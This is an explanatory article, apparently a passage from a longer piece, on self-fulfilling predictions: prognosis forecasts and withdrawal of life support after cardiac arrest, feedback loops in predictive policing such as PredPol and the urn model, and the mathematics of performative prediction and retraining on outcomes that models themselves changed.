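- A score of 20% covers 40 men whose real risk is 10% and 10 women whose real risk is 60%. Their average risk is 20%.

The model is calibrated for the population as a whole, and using it is better than treating all 100 people or none. But 10 men whose risk is below the threshold receive treatment, and 10 women whose risk is above it do not. Both groups would have done better if every woman and no man had been treated.

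For a more basic reason, this guarantee doesn't justify using the radiotherapy model. Decision-curve analysis usually counts treating someone who would otherwise have had the bad outcome as a success. That makes sense when a model predicts what will happen without treatment and the treatment can prevent it. But the radiotherapy model predicted survival *with* treatment, and the centre used that prediction to decide whom not to treat.

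### How far the proof applies

Van Amsterdam and colleagues derive their results in a deliberately simple setting. Real models use many measurements, and few hospitals start from a policy of treating everyone or no one. If doctors at the centre had already been withholding radiotherapy from some patients with fast-growing tumours, adopting the model would have changed less, and the table might not apply. A change in the mix of patients could also shift the AUC, independently of treatment. They leave most of these complications to future work.

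For this reason, the paper offers the table as a way to look back at a model that a hospital adopted without proper testing, and doesn't recommend it for monitoring new models. It favours a randomised trial that gives only some caregivers access to the model and compares how their patients fare.

The researchers also used simulations to test whether harmful self-fulfilling models arise only under extreme conditions. They varied the strength of a treatment and how much its effect differed between two groups, and kept only treatments that helped on average. Harmful models with a stable or rising AUC appeared at moderate treatment effects and without large differences between the groups. In some cases the AUC rose by more than 0.1. The conditions are therefore not extreme, but a simulation can't show how often real hospitals meet them.

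The people most at risk may be those who have already received poor care. An accurate model will predict poor outcomes for a group that was treated badly in the past, and doctors who then withhold an effective treatment as futile will continue the neglect. Peter Bannister of the Institution of Engineering and Technology similarly warned in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study suggesting potential patient harms* that wide use of AI in clinical decisions could further marginalise patients with poor access to treatment.

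None of this shows that a particular model has harmed patients, and van Amsterdam and colleagues used no patient data. The best clinical evidence for the mechanism is about forecasts made mainly by doctors.

### Withdrawing life support after cardiac arrest

Many patients remain in a coma after doctors restart their hearts. Doctors use reflexes, brain scans and other tests to forecast whether such a patient will recover. If they forecast a poor outcome, doctors and relatives may decide to withdraw life support, and the patient usually dies.

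In *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?*, Mertens, King and colleagues (2022) describe a hypothetical 62-year-old patient, Hans, whose doctors and family make this decision. The researchers accept that it can be highly reasonable. But if the forecast was wrong, nobody can learn from the mistake, because Hans dies whether or not the forecast was correct. Doctors may become more confident in their judgement with every such death, even though none of these deaths tested it.

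Researchers can't ethically withdraw life support at random to measure the effect, so May, Ruthazer and colleagues (2019) used a patient registry in *Early withdrawal of life support after resuscitation from cardiac arrest is common*. Doctors withdrew life support from 1,162 patients, 43% of the total, and did so early for 459 of them. All 459 died. Among similar patients who did not have early withdrawal, 21% had a good outcome. The researchers estimated that 19% of the early-withdrawal group, about 87 people, would have had a good outcome without early withdrawal.

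The comparison could only match patients on what the registry recorded. Doctors may have seen signs of severe brain damage that weren't in the registry, in which case the true number is lower. But early withdrawal was more common in the United States even after the researchers accounted for other recorded differences, which suggests that local practice, as well as the patient's condition, affected who died.

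In a later study, *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest Who Die After Limitations*, Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025) asked experts to judge individual cases. The study covered 2,391 comatose patients treated at one US centre between 2010 and 2022. Of these, 620 woke and left hospital alive, and 340 had a clearly poor outcome. The other 1,431 died in circumstances that left their chances of recovery uncertain. Doctors had withdrawn life support from 867 because of a poor neurological outlook, and 564 died of organ failure or another cardiac arrest.

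Three or four experts from a panel of 38 usually reviewed each uncertain death. They estimated the chance that the patient would have woken and left hospital alive if life support had continued.

| Estimated chance of recovery | Cases where at least one expert thought so | Cases where every expert thought so |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1% | 913 (63.8%) | 227 (15.9%) |
| At least 5% | 443 (31.0%) | 70 (4.9%) |
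| At least 10% | 203 (14.2%) | 18 (1.3%) |

The study's main figure, 63.8%, is the share of patients for whom at least one expert put the chance of recovery at 1% or more. It does not mean that nearly two thirds of these patients would have recovered. The median estimate was below 1%, and in 36.2% of cases all the experts put the chance below 1%.

The estimates may be too pessimistic or too optimistic. The experts knew that the patients had died, and they had trained in a system where withdrawing life support hides mistaken prognoses. Elmer and colleagues tested them on 30 patients who had recovered, without revealing the outcomes, and even their lowest estimate of the chance of recovery was above 25%. But the experts saw those patients' information up to discharge, so recognising a recovery was easier than forecasting one from the first few days. Nobody could test their estimates for the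 patients who died.

A 1% chance may also be too small to change a family's decision, and some patients would not want to live with severe disability. Elmer and colleagues stress that their results do not show whether any individual decision was right.

### Evidence that the forecasts are often correct

Patients whose treatment continues despite a bad forecast provide a better test of its accuracy. In *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy*, Goetze, Rémi and colleagues (2026) followed 101 patients at eight German hospitals. All were still in a coma three days after their cardiac arrest, and none had life support withdrawn in the first four weeks. A year later, 33 had a good outcome, meaning they could at least walk without another person's help.

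The researchers checked four warning signs that guidelines recommend: missing eye reflexes, severely abnormal brain waves, missing brain responses to nerve stimulation, and high blood levels of a protein that damaged nerve cells release. No patient with two or more of these signs within 14 days had a good outcome. The researchers also examined 39 patients excluded because doctors had withdrawn their treatment early. Their test results were at least as bad as those of patients known to have done poorly, and did not resemble those of patients who recovered.

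That is good evidence that self-fulfilling forecasts do not explain most of these deaths. But with only 33 good outcomes, a test that is wrong for a few per cent of recoverable patients could easily have made no mistakes. Doctors and families also knew the test results, which may have influenced later care.

*Prognostic value of 'late' electroencephalography recordings in patients with cardiopulmonal resuscitation* provides smaller-scale evidence for the same conclusion. It describes a hospital where some patients stayed on life support despite poor test results. Doctors followed them over the long term and found no unexpected late recoveries.

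Single signs were less reliable than combinations, especially early on. In Goetze and colleagues' study, 5 of 29 patients who eventually did well had missing eye reflexes in the first week. By the end of the second week, the figure was 1 of 33. A doctor who relied on that sign alone in the first week could have given up on patients who were going to recover.

The danger is therefore probably greatest when doctors act early or on mixed evidence. Among the German patients studied in *Use of Prognostication Instruments in Prognostication Procedures of Postanoxic Coma Patients*, doctors limited treatment early for about a third of those whose outlook was still indeterminate.

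Some clinical trials now try to prevent this. The protocol in *Fever management with or without a temperature control device* bars doctors from withdrawing life support because of a presumed poor outcome until a formal assessment at 72 hours. The physician who makes the assessment doesn't know which treatment the patient received and gives no advice on withdrawal. Waiting gives more patients time to wake, but doctors still can't learn what would have happened to those whose treatment stops afterwards if it had continued.

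### What a model learns from these deaths

A predictive model can pick up this problem from its training records. If engineers count every death after treatment was withdrawn as a failure to recover, the model will largely learn when doctors used to stop treatment. Its forecast for the next patient may then seem neutral even though it reflects those past decisions.

In *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this by using the expert estimates that Elmer and colleagues had collected. Their data covered 2,497 patients, of whom 1,429 had uncertain outcomes. They tested each model separately on patients with known outcomes and on patients with only expert estimates.

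Models with similar AUCs on the known outcomes sometimes estimated quite different chances of recovery for patients whose outcomes were uncertain. When Shen and colleagues trained their own model to agree more closely with the experts, it generally became less accurate on the known outcomes. They don't treat the experts as correct, so their results can't show which model was best. But a hospital choosing by AUC could pick either of two models without noticing that their estimates differ for the patients whose treatment is most in doubt. Even a small difference in a very low estimate can matter when families are deciding whether to continue life support.

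## True records collected only where the system looked

When doctors withdraw life support, nobody finds out whether the patient would have recovered. Many decision systems have a similar gap in their records because they learn outcomes only for the cases they acted on, which is called *selective observation*. Lenders don't learn whether the applicants they rejected would have repaid, and employers don't learn how rejected candidates would have done the job. Such records can be misleading as a whole even if every entry is true.

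Researchers have studied the problem most closely in policing. The US company PredPol, later called Geolitica, sold software that divides a city into small squares and tells officers which ones to patrol. It adapted a model of earthquake aftershocks, in which the expected rate of crime in a square at time *t* is

λ(*t*) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(*t* − *t*ᵢ))

Here μ is the square's background rate, and the sum covers the crimes already recorded there, at times *t*ᵢ. Each recorded crime raises the rate by θω, and the increase fades at a speed set by ω. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) repeats an explanation of why this model works better for earthquakes than for crime. Seismographs are everywhere and detect earthquakes wherever they happen, but police officers are not everywhere to detect crimes.

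### Two areas and one officer

In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) reduce the problem to two areas, A and B, and one officer who visits one of them each day. They represent the police file as an urn of coloured balls, one colour for each area. Each morning the officer draws a ball at random, puts it back and visits the area of that colour. If the officer sees a crime there, the officer adds another ball of that colour to the urn. An area with 60% of the records therefore has a 60% chance of the next visit.

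The model is generous to the police. Officers find crime at its true rate wherever they go, and they record it accurately.

Suppose the two areas have the same crime rate. A's share of the urn then settles at a random value rather than at one half. That value is drawn from a beta distribution whose two parameters are the starting numbers of balls. If each area starts with one record, every long-run share from 0% to 100% is equally likely. If each starts with ten, A's share ends up between about 29% and 71% in 95% of cases. If earlier patrols left 80 records for A and 20 for B, A's long-run share averages 80%, although its crime rate is no higher. Collecting more records doesn't correct this, because on average the new ones arrive in the same proportions as the old.

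Now suppose that 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B turn up a crime. A then has 0.10 / 0.21, or 47.6%, of the crime. Ensign and colleagues prove that the officer nevertheless ends up going only to B. The difference between the areas counts twice, since B gets more visits and each visit finds more crime. Even a file that starts out exactly right won't stay right. If 47.6% of its records come from A, then A's expected share of new records is

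(0.476 × 0.10) / (0.476 × 0.10 + 0.524 × 0.11) = 45.2%

These records lower A's share of the file, so A gets fewer visits and its share falls further.

The proof describes the long run, which can take a very long time to arrive. In this model, A's records grow roughly as the 10/11 power of B's, so B needs about 2,000 times as many records before the ratio of A's records to B's halves. An officer who started with ten records for each area would need around 800 years to reach two visits to B for every visit to A. With rates this close, chance differences in the early records would matter far more in practice.

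The drift is faster when crime rates differ more or the system discards old records. Ensign and colleagues ran the urn model with estimates of drug use in two areas of Oakland, California. The area with the most police records had an estimated 3.69 incidents a day, and a randomly chosen area had 2.36. Each ball had a 1% chance of disappearing every round. Over 1,000 simulated days, the patrols converged on the first area, although it had 61% of the two areas' combined drug use.

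### Adding residents' reports

Residents also report crimes, and their reports reach the police whether or not an officer is nearby. Let *w* be the weight of these reports in the data and 1 − *w* the weight of incidents that officers discover. If *a* and *b* are the two crime rates, A's long-run share *x* is the smaller solution of

(1 − *w*)(*b* − *a*)*x*² − [(1 − *w*)(*b* − *a*) + *w*(*a* + *b*)]*x* + *wa* = 0

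With *a* = 0.10, *b* = 0.11 and equal weights, this becomes 0.005*x*² − 0.11*x* + 0.05 = 0, so

*x* = (0.11 − √0.0111) / 0.01 = 46.4%

With a weight of 5% on reports, it becomes 0.0095*x*² − 0.02*x* + 0.005 = 0, so

*x* = (0.02 − √0.00021) / 0.019 = 29.0%

We can check the second answer by assuming that A gets 29% of visits. On average, A then adds 0.29 × 0.95 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.0325 records to the file each day, and B adds 0.71 × 0.95 × 0.11 + 0.05 × 0.11 = 0.0797. A's share of the new records is 0.0325 / 0.1122, or 29%, so its share of the file stays the same.

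| Weight of residents' reports | A's long-run share of patrols |
|---|---|
| 100% | 47.6% (the true share) |
| 50% | 46.4% |
| 5% | 29.0% |
| 1% | 9.0% |
| 0% | 0% |

Reports therefore keep the estimate close to the truth unless the system gives them very little weight, at least when the crime rates are similar. The error is larger when the rates differ more. For the two Oakland areas, equal weights would send 66% of patrols to the first area instead of 61%.

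This calculation assumes that residents everywhere are equally likely to report a crime. Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021), in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, dropped that assumption in a simulation of Bogotá that gave each district its own reporting rate. The model used only crimes reported by victims, not crimes found by patrols, and it still predicted too few hotspots in districts where victims seldom report.

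It isn't obvious which areas lose out, because sources conflict on who reports crime less. The Markup says that in the United States white people and those with higher incomes are less likely to report crimes. Isaac's doctoral dissertation, *Human in the Loop* (2018), cites British research in which most non-white groups and people on low incomes reported less, and US research in which non-white victims reported less. A police force would need a local survey of victims to know which groups are underrepresented in its own crime reports.

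### Discounting what patrols were likely to find

Ensign and colleagues propose a simple correction to the data before they reach the model. When an officer discovers a crime, the system keeps the record with a probability equal to the *other* area's share of patrols. If A gets 90% of visits and B gets 10%, the system keeps 10% of the incidents found in A and 90% of those found in B. With true crime rates of *a* and *b*, A's kept records arrive at a rate of 0.9 × 0.1 × *a* and B's at 0.1 × 0.9 × *b*. The patrol shares cancel, so the kept records have the same ratio as the true crime rates, *a* to *b*.

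Survey statisticians use the same idea when some people are more likely than others to be in a sample. They weight each answer by the inverse of the person's chance of selection. Residents' reports don't depend on patrols, so the correction doesn't change them.

In the Oakland simulations, the corrected urn converged on the true shares. The researchers also put the filter in front of PredPol's published algorithm without changing the algorithm. Its estimates had varied widely from run to run, but with the filter they fluctuated around the correct share.

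In the example with a 90–10 split and equal crime rates, the method throws away 82% of discovered incidents. It also requires officers to visit every area at least sometimes, because no weighting can recover crimes from a place where nobody looked. It corrects only for how often officers visit, so the records remain skewed if officers in one area stop more people per visit or overlook more offences. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solution might not work once discovery and reporting rates no longer match the true rates.

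### Right about the records, wrong about the crime

Once the officer goes only to B, the model forecasts that every newly discovered crime will be in B, and every forecast matches the police file. But nearly half of crime happens in A, so the model is badly wrong as an estimate of where crime happens. Ensign and colleagues likewise say that PredPol predicts where people will report or discover incidents, not where crime will occur.

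The outputs are locally correct because the test uses the same records as the model. A complete record of crime would solve the problem, but the system's own decisions keep the record incomplete. The hospital software that predicted costs, by contrast, would have ranked patients wrongly even with complete financial records. This case also differs from that of the bank that raised its interest rate, because the crime rates in the urn model stay at 10% and 11% throughout and only the records change.

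The urn records crimes but not the visits when the officer found none. If the officer also logged those visits, the file would show 10 crimes per 100 visits to A and 11 per 100 to B, and the model could estimate both rates correctly as long as visits to both continued. PredPol's formula has no term for how much time officers spent in a square, so it can't distinguish a dangerous place from a heavily watched one.

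Whether sending everyone to B counts as failure depends on the aim. Ensign and colleagues want each area to receive police in proportion to its crime. A police chief whose only aim was to discover the most crimes would prefer B, where 100 visits find 11 crimes on average, compared with 10.5 if the officer divided the visits in proportion to crime. But if A's crime rate later rose to 20%, even that chief would miss the increase, because no officer would be there to discover it.

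*Steps Towards Value-Aligned Systems* (Osoba, Boudreaux and Yeung, 2020) uses runaway loops like this one to argue for auditing whole decision systems. An algorithm that treats every record alike can look fair when examined alone, even though earlier decisions about where to patrol determine which records it receives.

### The Oakland simulation

In 2016 Kristian Lum and William Isaac tested PredPol's published algorithm on Oakland police records of drug crime. To estimate drug use independently of the police, they combined a national health survey with a synthetic population of the city. According to Isaac's dissertation, estimated drug use was spread across Oakland, but police records clustered in West Oakland and Fruitvale, where most residents were non-white and had low incomes. The algorithm's predictions followed the police records, so it would have subjected Black residents to targeted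 policing at about twice the rate of white residents.

The researchers then added feedback by assuming a 20% chance each day that officers would discover additional crime in the squares they targeted. The algorithm's estimates increasingly placed most crime in those squares.

Critics objected that PredPol did not forecast drug crime and that people don't always use drugs at home. Lum answered them in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*. The study used drug crime because health surveys offer a separate measure of it. The feedback result doesn't depend on where people use drugs, since extra discoveries would skew even a representative set of records.

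The simulation shows how the algorithm would respond if patrols found more crime and police fed it back into the system. The researchers assumed these extra discoveries, so the simulation can't show how often real patrols make them.

### What the Los Angeles trial tested

The Los Angeles Police Department ran a randomised trial in three divisions between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, officers received a map of 20 boxes, each 500 feet square, to patrol when they had time between other duties. The boxes came from either PredPol's algorithm or a human analyst, with the source picked at random each day, and the officers didn't know which it was.

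*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) compared arrests on the two kinds of day and found no significant difference in the proportion of arrests by ethnic group, either across the divisions or inside the boxes. Brantingham and Mohler had co-founded PredPol. Arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled on the algorithm's days, but the algorithm also chose boxes with more crime. Arrests per crime on those days were about the same in two divisions and lower in the third, at 8.5% compared with 14.9%.

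Isaac disputes the finding about ethnicity. The dissertation converts the arrests inside the boxes to rates per 100,000 residents and reports a significant increase for Black residents, including a 122% rise in one division. The increase deserves attention, but the significance test is doubtful because it appears to treat rates per 100,000 as numbers of arrests, which can make a few arrests in a small group look like strong evidence. Adjusting for population also can't change the percentage increase, because the same people lived there on both kinds of day.

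Even if the original finding is right, it doesn't contradict the urn model. The trial's algorithm used data on burglary, car theft and theft from cars, which victims usually report themselves, so it resembled the top rows of the table, where feedback has little effect. Most arrests were for other offences. In the department's data for one division, property crimes made up only about 11% of arrests, so most arrests in the boxes would not have influenced later predictions.

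The design also couldn't reveal a bias that built up slowly, because the two kinds of day alternated in the same streets and both the algorithm and the analyst would have had access to records from earlier days of either kind. Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, point out that the trial did not examine where police were concentrated after the system had been used for a long time. Brantingham and colleagues themselves say that pessimism may be warranted if a system used arrests or offences that police have discretion to pursue.

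The trial was originally meant to test whether the forecasts reduced crime. Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015) reported it, along with a second trial in Kent, England, in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*. At the average amount of patrol time, crime in Los Angeles fell by 7.4% with the algorithm's maps and 3.5% with the analysts', but the estimates were too imprecise to show that the algorithm did better. Isaac also describes a randomised trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, which found no significant change in property crime.

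### When patrols reduce the records

Patrols can also prevent crime, which reduces the number of crimes recorded. Jabri (2023), in *Algorithmic Policing*, found a way to measure this effect in a large US jurisdiction that used PredPol. In November 2019 the police added two kinds of burglary to the crimes behind their daytime predictions, which changed the boxes that officers saw. The software kept calculating the old boxes in the background, so Jabri could compare boxes from the old method that officers had received with boxes from the same method that they hadn't.

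Sending officers to a box reduced serious property and violent crime by about three crimes per 1,000 boxes, and there was no evidence that the crime moved nearby. Recorded traffic incidents may have increased. If police feed burglaries and robberies into the model, successful patrols lower a box's later score, but patrols can raise the score if police feed in traffic offences. Jabri concludes that the direction of the feedback depends on which crimes a department feeds into the model.

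Racial disparities in arrests grew in both categories. For serious violent crime, they grew because arrests of white people fell. For traffic incidents, there was weaker evidence that arrests of Black people rose. A department can therefore avoid a runaway feedback loop in its predictions and still change who gets arrested.

Evidence from ordinary use is harder to interpret. The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021) analysed PredPol's predictions. PredPol predicted crime every day in some neighbourhoods, which were more often home to Black, Latino and poorer residents, and went years without predicting any in many whiter and richer areas. But in the 11 jurisdictions that supplied arrest records, arrest rates in the predicted areas were the same whether or not PredPol had predicted a crime there at the time. One possible explanation is that officers ignored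 the predictions and the feedback loop never started. Only one agency gave The Markup enough data to examine how officers followed the predictions.

In a 300-day simulation of Baltimore, Semsar and colleagues found feedback loops with both PredPol and conventional *hot spots policing*, which sends officers to places with many recent crimes. Each officer had a 50% chance of detecting a crime in the same neighbourhood, so three officers had an 87.5% chance (1 − 0.5³). PredPol detected the largest share of crimes in seven of eight scenarios and had the smallest racial gap in police presence in five, but its bias grew faster, so it might do worse over a longer period. In some scenarios the loop sent more police to white neighbourhoods, the opposite of the Oakland result.

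The Baltimore study started from recorded crimes and treated them as all the crimes that occurred. It can compare how two methods respond to the same records, but it can't measure how far those records already differ from actual crime.

### Use in 2025 and 2026

Police forces still use these systems. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) cites a knife-crime model at West Midlands Police in England as a deployed example of hotspot prediction. The paper also warns that offences discovered through stop and search can send officers back to the same places. *Policing and AI*, from the British research network SPRITE+ Hub, lists hotspot prediction among the uses of AI that UK police are trying or already applying. In *Demand Limits on Police AI*, the campaign group Liberty wants binding rules on the data police can feed into such systems,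 along with independent testing before and during use.

Butt (2026) reports in Law360 Canada that Canadian police still use predictive tools without formal, government-led audits of their effects on racial discrimination. R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6* (July 2026) is more favourable to prediction in the United States. It describes the most disciplined and transparent forms as a natural extension of hot spots policing, which has strong evidence behind it, but finds more mixed results for other applications.

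Police still observe some neighbourhoods more than others, which can start a feedback loop. *Smartphone Data Reveal Neighborhood-Level Racial Disparities in Police Presence* (2025) found that officers spend more time in neighbourhoods with more Black or Hispanic residents, even after accounting for violent crime and social conditions. Some of that time may be a response to calls or to needs that the study didn't measure. But a model that counts the offences officers see, without adjusting for how long they spent looking, will estimate more crime where officers spend more time, even if the true crime rates are the same.

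Predictive policing now covers drivers as well as places. Techdirt's *predictive policing* coverage in September 2026 describes an investigation by the news outlet 404 Media into US Border Patrol units. The units analyse Americans' financial activity and other data, then pass intelligence to local police, who stop drivers not suspected of any specific crime. Police can learn from searches at those stops how often the selected drivers were carrying something illegal, but they would also have to search some drivers the units didn't select to learn whether the selection works better than chance.

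## Retraining a model on outcomes it has changed

When a model's predictions become less accurate, engineers usually retrain it on newer records. But if using the model changed the outcomes, each new model learns from the effects of the previous one, as happened at the bank that raised its interest rate. Retraining can then lead the system to decision rules that nobody chose. The police urn model differs in that only the records changed, not people's actual outcomes.

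### The mathematics of performative prediction

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) introduced performative prediction to study this process. In ordinary machine learning, researchers assume that data come from a fixed source and look for the model with the lowest average *loss*, a measure of how bad each prediction is. Performative prediction replaces the fixed source with a *distribution map*, D. For a model defined by the numbers θ, D(θ) is the collection of cases and outcomes that results from using it. For a bank that uses a model to set interest rates, D(θ) would describe the borrowers and repayments that result from those rates.

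The *performative risk* of a model is its average loss on the data that its own use produces:

PR(θ) = average of ℓ(*z*; θ) over cases *z* from D(θ)

Here ℓ is the loss. The model appears twice because it both makes the predictions and influences the outcomes. Retraining takes only the first role into account. It uses data produced by the current model, θₜ, and picks the next one as follows:

θₜ₊₁ = the θ with the lowest average ℓ(*z*; θ) over cases *z* from D(θₜ)

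A *performatively stable* model is one that retraining leaves unchanged. A *performatively optimal* model has the lowest performative risk of the available models. "Optimal" refers only to prediction error, so such a model need not lead to the best outcomes for anyone.

The basic theory assumes that the same model always produces the same data, however long it has been in use. In practice, a model's effects can build up over time, and Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe later versions of the theory that allow for this.

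### A coin that responds to its forecast

The difference between stable and optimal models shows up in an example that Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues give about a biased coin. Suppose the coin lands heads 70% of the time if nobody influences it. Publishing a forecast changes that. Each percentage point by which the forecast exceeds 50% adds 0.2 points to the chance of heads:

chance of heads = 0.5 + μ + ε × (forecast − 0.5), with μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.2

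A model trained on old tosses forecasts a 70% chance of heads, and publishing this forecast raises the rate of heads to 74%. The retrained model forecasts 74%, which raises the rate to 74.8%. Further retraining brings the forecast closer to 0.5 + μ/(1 − ε), or 75%. A forecast of 75% leads to heads 75% of the time, so it is exactly right and retraining no longer changes it.

But a different forecast, 0.5 + μ/(1 − 2ε), or about 83%, has the lowest error, even though the coin then lands heads only about 77% of the time.

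| Forecast | Actual rate of heads | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 70% (first model) | 74% | 0.194 |
| 75% (stable) | 75% | 0.188 |
| 83% (lowest error) | 77% | 0.183 |

The squared error is the sum of the coin's unpredictability, which is greatest when heads and tails are equally likely, and the square of the gap between the forecast and the true rate. Moving the forecast from 75% to 83% adds about 0.004 to the error by widening the gap, but removes about 0.009 by making the coin more predictable. Minimising the error therefore favours forecasts that make outcomes more predictable, even if those forecasts are further from the true rate.

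The exaggerated forecast does some good if heads represents a patient taking a prescribed medicine. But if heads represents a borrower defaulting, the model with the lowest error causes more defaults than the stable one and also overstates them.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call these two ways of reducing error *learning* and *steering*. Learning means fitting the current data better, and steering means moving the data to where prediction is easier. On tosses made under the stable forecast, a forecast of 83% has an error of 0.194, worse than the current 0.188. Its error falls to 0.183 only after its publication has changed the coin. Ordinary retraining compares models only on data the current model produced, so it would reject this forecast.

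### Where retraining settles

In the coin example, each retraining removes four fifths of the remaining distance to the stable forecast. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues prove a general version of this result using three quantities:

- ε, the *sensitivity*, limits how far the data can move when the model changes by a given amount.
- β limits how much a change in the data can alter the slope of the loss, which determines where retraining moves the model.
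- γ measures how sharply the loss curves upwards around the best-fitting model.

If ε is less than γ/β, meaning that the model's influence on the data is weak compared with how firmly the data determine the model, retraining converges to a single stable model from any starting point. Each round multiplies the distance to that model by at most εβ/γ, so if εβ/γ is one half, ten rounds reduce the distance at least a thousandfold. If any of the conditions fails, retraining may never converge.

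The same paper proves that stable and optimal models lie close together when the model's influence is small enough, but the limit it places on the distance can be too loose to be useful. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) shows that retraining can converge to the worst available model.

A simple version of their example has a model consisting of one number, θ, between −1 and 1. Using the model produces data *z* = 0.75θ, and the loss is θ²/2 − θ*z*. A lower loss is better, and it can be negative. Suppose the current model is θ = 1:

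1. The data are *z* = 0.75, and the current model's loss is −0.25.
2. Retraining picks θ = 0.75, which improves the loss on those data to −0.28.
3. Using the new model moves the data to *z* = 0.56, and its loss there is −0.14, worse than before.

In every later round, retraining again lowers the loss on the data available at the time, but deploying the new model leaves the loss higher than it was under the previous one. The process converges to θ = 0, which has a loss of 0, the highest of any model in the range. If θ can take a wider range of values, the gap in loss between this model and the best one can be arbitrarily large.

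The convergence condition holds throughout, since β and γ are both 1 and ε is 0.75. Miller and colleagues show that this trap exists in their example whenever ε is between γ/(2β) and γ/β, so convergence does not show that retraining has worked.

The example is artificial, and the researchers do not suggest that real systems usually behave this way. They also prove that when ε is at most γ/(2β) and the data respond to the model in a sufficiently regular way, the performative risk is convex, or bowl-shaped. Engineers can then minimize it by making small changes to the model and measuring the loss after each deployment. This takes more deployments than retraining, and it still finds only the model with the lowest prediction error.

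### Why the data can't refute a stable model

Engineers can easily check whether a model is stable by training a new model on data collected while the first is in use and seeing whether the new one does any better. They can't check this way whether the model is optimal, because the data show how the world responds to only one model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a stable model to an echo chamber, where nothing people hear challenges what they already believe.

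In the coin example, the stable forecast is 75% and the coin lands heads 75% of the time. But two very different coins would produce the same records:

- One lands heads 75% of the time whatever anyone forecasts.
- The other would land heads only 65% of the time if nobody influenced it, but responds twice as strongly as the original coin, and 0.65 + 0.4 × 0.25 is also 0.75.

An analyst with data from a million tosses under the 75% forecast could not tell the three coins apart. But a neutral forecast of 50% would leave the first of these coins at 75% and lower the original to 70% and the other to 65%. For the same reason, the bank could not tell from its records whether its higher interest rate caused defaults.

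When the forecast rose from 70% to 74%, the rate of heads rose from 74% to 74.8%. If nothing else changed in between, each extra point in the forecast added 0.2 points to the rate. Once the forecast settles at 75%, new tosses provide no more evidence of this effect, because the forecast no longer changes. An organisation that discards its old models and records can therefore lose the information it needs to measure the model's influence.

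### Prevention that undoes itself

The coin moves in the direction of its forecast, but many systems are meant to prevent the outcome they forecast. Suppose 1,000 similar patients come to a hospital each year, and 30% of them would develop a serious complication without extra care. Extra care halves the risk to 15%, and the hospital gives it to patients with a predicted risk of 20% or more.

The first model, trained on records from before the program, estimates the risk at 30%. The patients get extra care, and 150 of them develop the complication instead of 300. Engineers then retrain the model on that year's records, and it estimates the risk at 15%. This matches the records but is below the threshold, so the hospital withdraws the care. The next year, 300 patients develop the complication. The next model estimates 30% again, and the cycle repeats.

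Each retrained model fits the latest records, but complications average 225 a year, compared with 150 if the care had continued. The program fails every other year because the model has just been retrained on outcomes from a year in which the program worked.

Keeping the old records slows the cycle but doesn't end it. If engineers train each model on all the records so far, starting with one year from before the program, the hospital provides the care for three years, until the average risk in the records has fallen to 18.75%. It then stops the care for a year. After that, it provides the care in two years out of every three.

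Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues give a starker example, in which an event never happens if its forecast probability is at least one half and always happens otherwise. Retraining makes the forecast alternate between 0 and 1 forever. The forecast with the lowest error is one half, even though the event then never happens. Similarly, the forecast with the lowest squared error for the hospital is 20%, which is five points too high but keeps the patients above the threshold. Minimising error favoured more heads in the coin example, but in the hospital it favours fewer complications, because an event with a 15% chance is easier to predict than one with a 30% chance.

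Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2021) analysed repeated updating of this kind in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*. They showed that the scores can end up alternating between two values or converge to a point where they predict their own effect, and argued that neither result is desirable.

The estimates can converge if the hospital replaces its threshold with a sliding scale. Suppose patients with higher scores get more care, and this care lowers their actual risk by half a point for each percentage point of predicted risk. The successive estimates are then 30%, 15%, 22.5%, 18.75% and so on, approaching 20%. An estimate of 20% is correct, because 30 − 0.5 × 20 = 20. But 200 patients a year then develop the complication, 50 more than in the first year of the program. The 20% is also neither the patients' risk without care nor their risk with the full amount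 of care.

### Simulated retraining in intensive care

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022) used real patient records to simulate repeated model retraining in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*. The study covered 130,000 critical care admissions at hospitals in New York and Boston, according to *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, Mount Sinai's news release about the published version.

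In the first simulation, the researchers divided the Boston records into ten periods and trained a model on one period to predict deaths after admission to intensive care. They then pretended that doctors used the model in the next period. When the model correctly predicted a death, the doctors had some chance of preventing it, and if they did, the researchers changed the recorded outcome to survival. They retrained the model on the altered records and repeated the process.

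Even when only 5% of correct warnings prevented a death, retraining the model once cut its AUC from 0.82 to 0.74. With each model's alarm threshold set to catch 90% of deaths, *specificity*, the share of survivors correctly left unflagged, fell from 0.44 to 0.27. False alarms therefore rose from 560 to 730 per 1,000 survivors. The retrained models also tended to underestimate risk.

A patient whom doctors save appears in the records as someone who had dangerous symptoms and survived. A model retrained on those records therefore underestimates how dangerous the symptoms are. Accuracy levelled off after two or three retrainings.

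The size of the drop also depends partly on the researchers' assumption that doctors would pay too little attention to some patients whom the model had correctly classed as low-risk, and that 1% of these patients would die as a result. Such deaths are hard to predict, so they may account for some of the lost accuracy. Vaid and colleagues say that retraining damages a model even with little or no such neglect. The fall in specificity, about 39%, is also at the top of the range in the published version, which ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) gives as 9% to 39% after one retraining.

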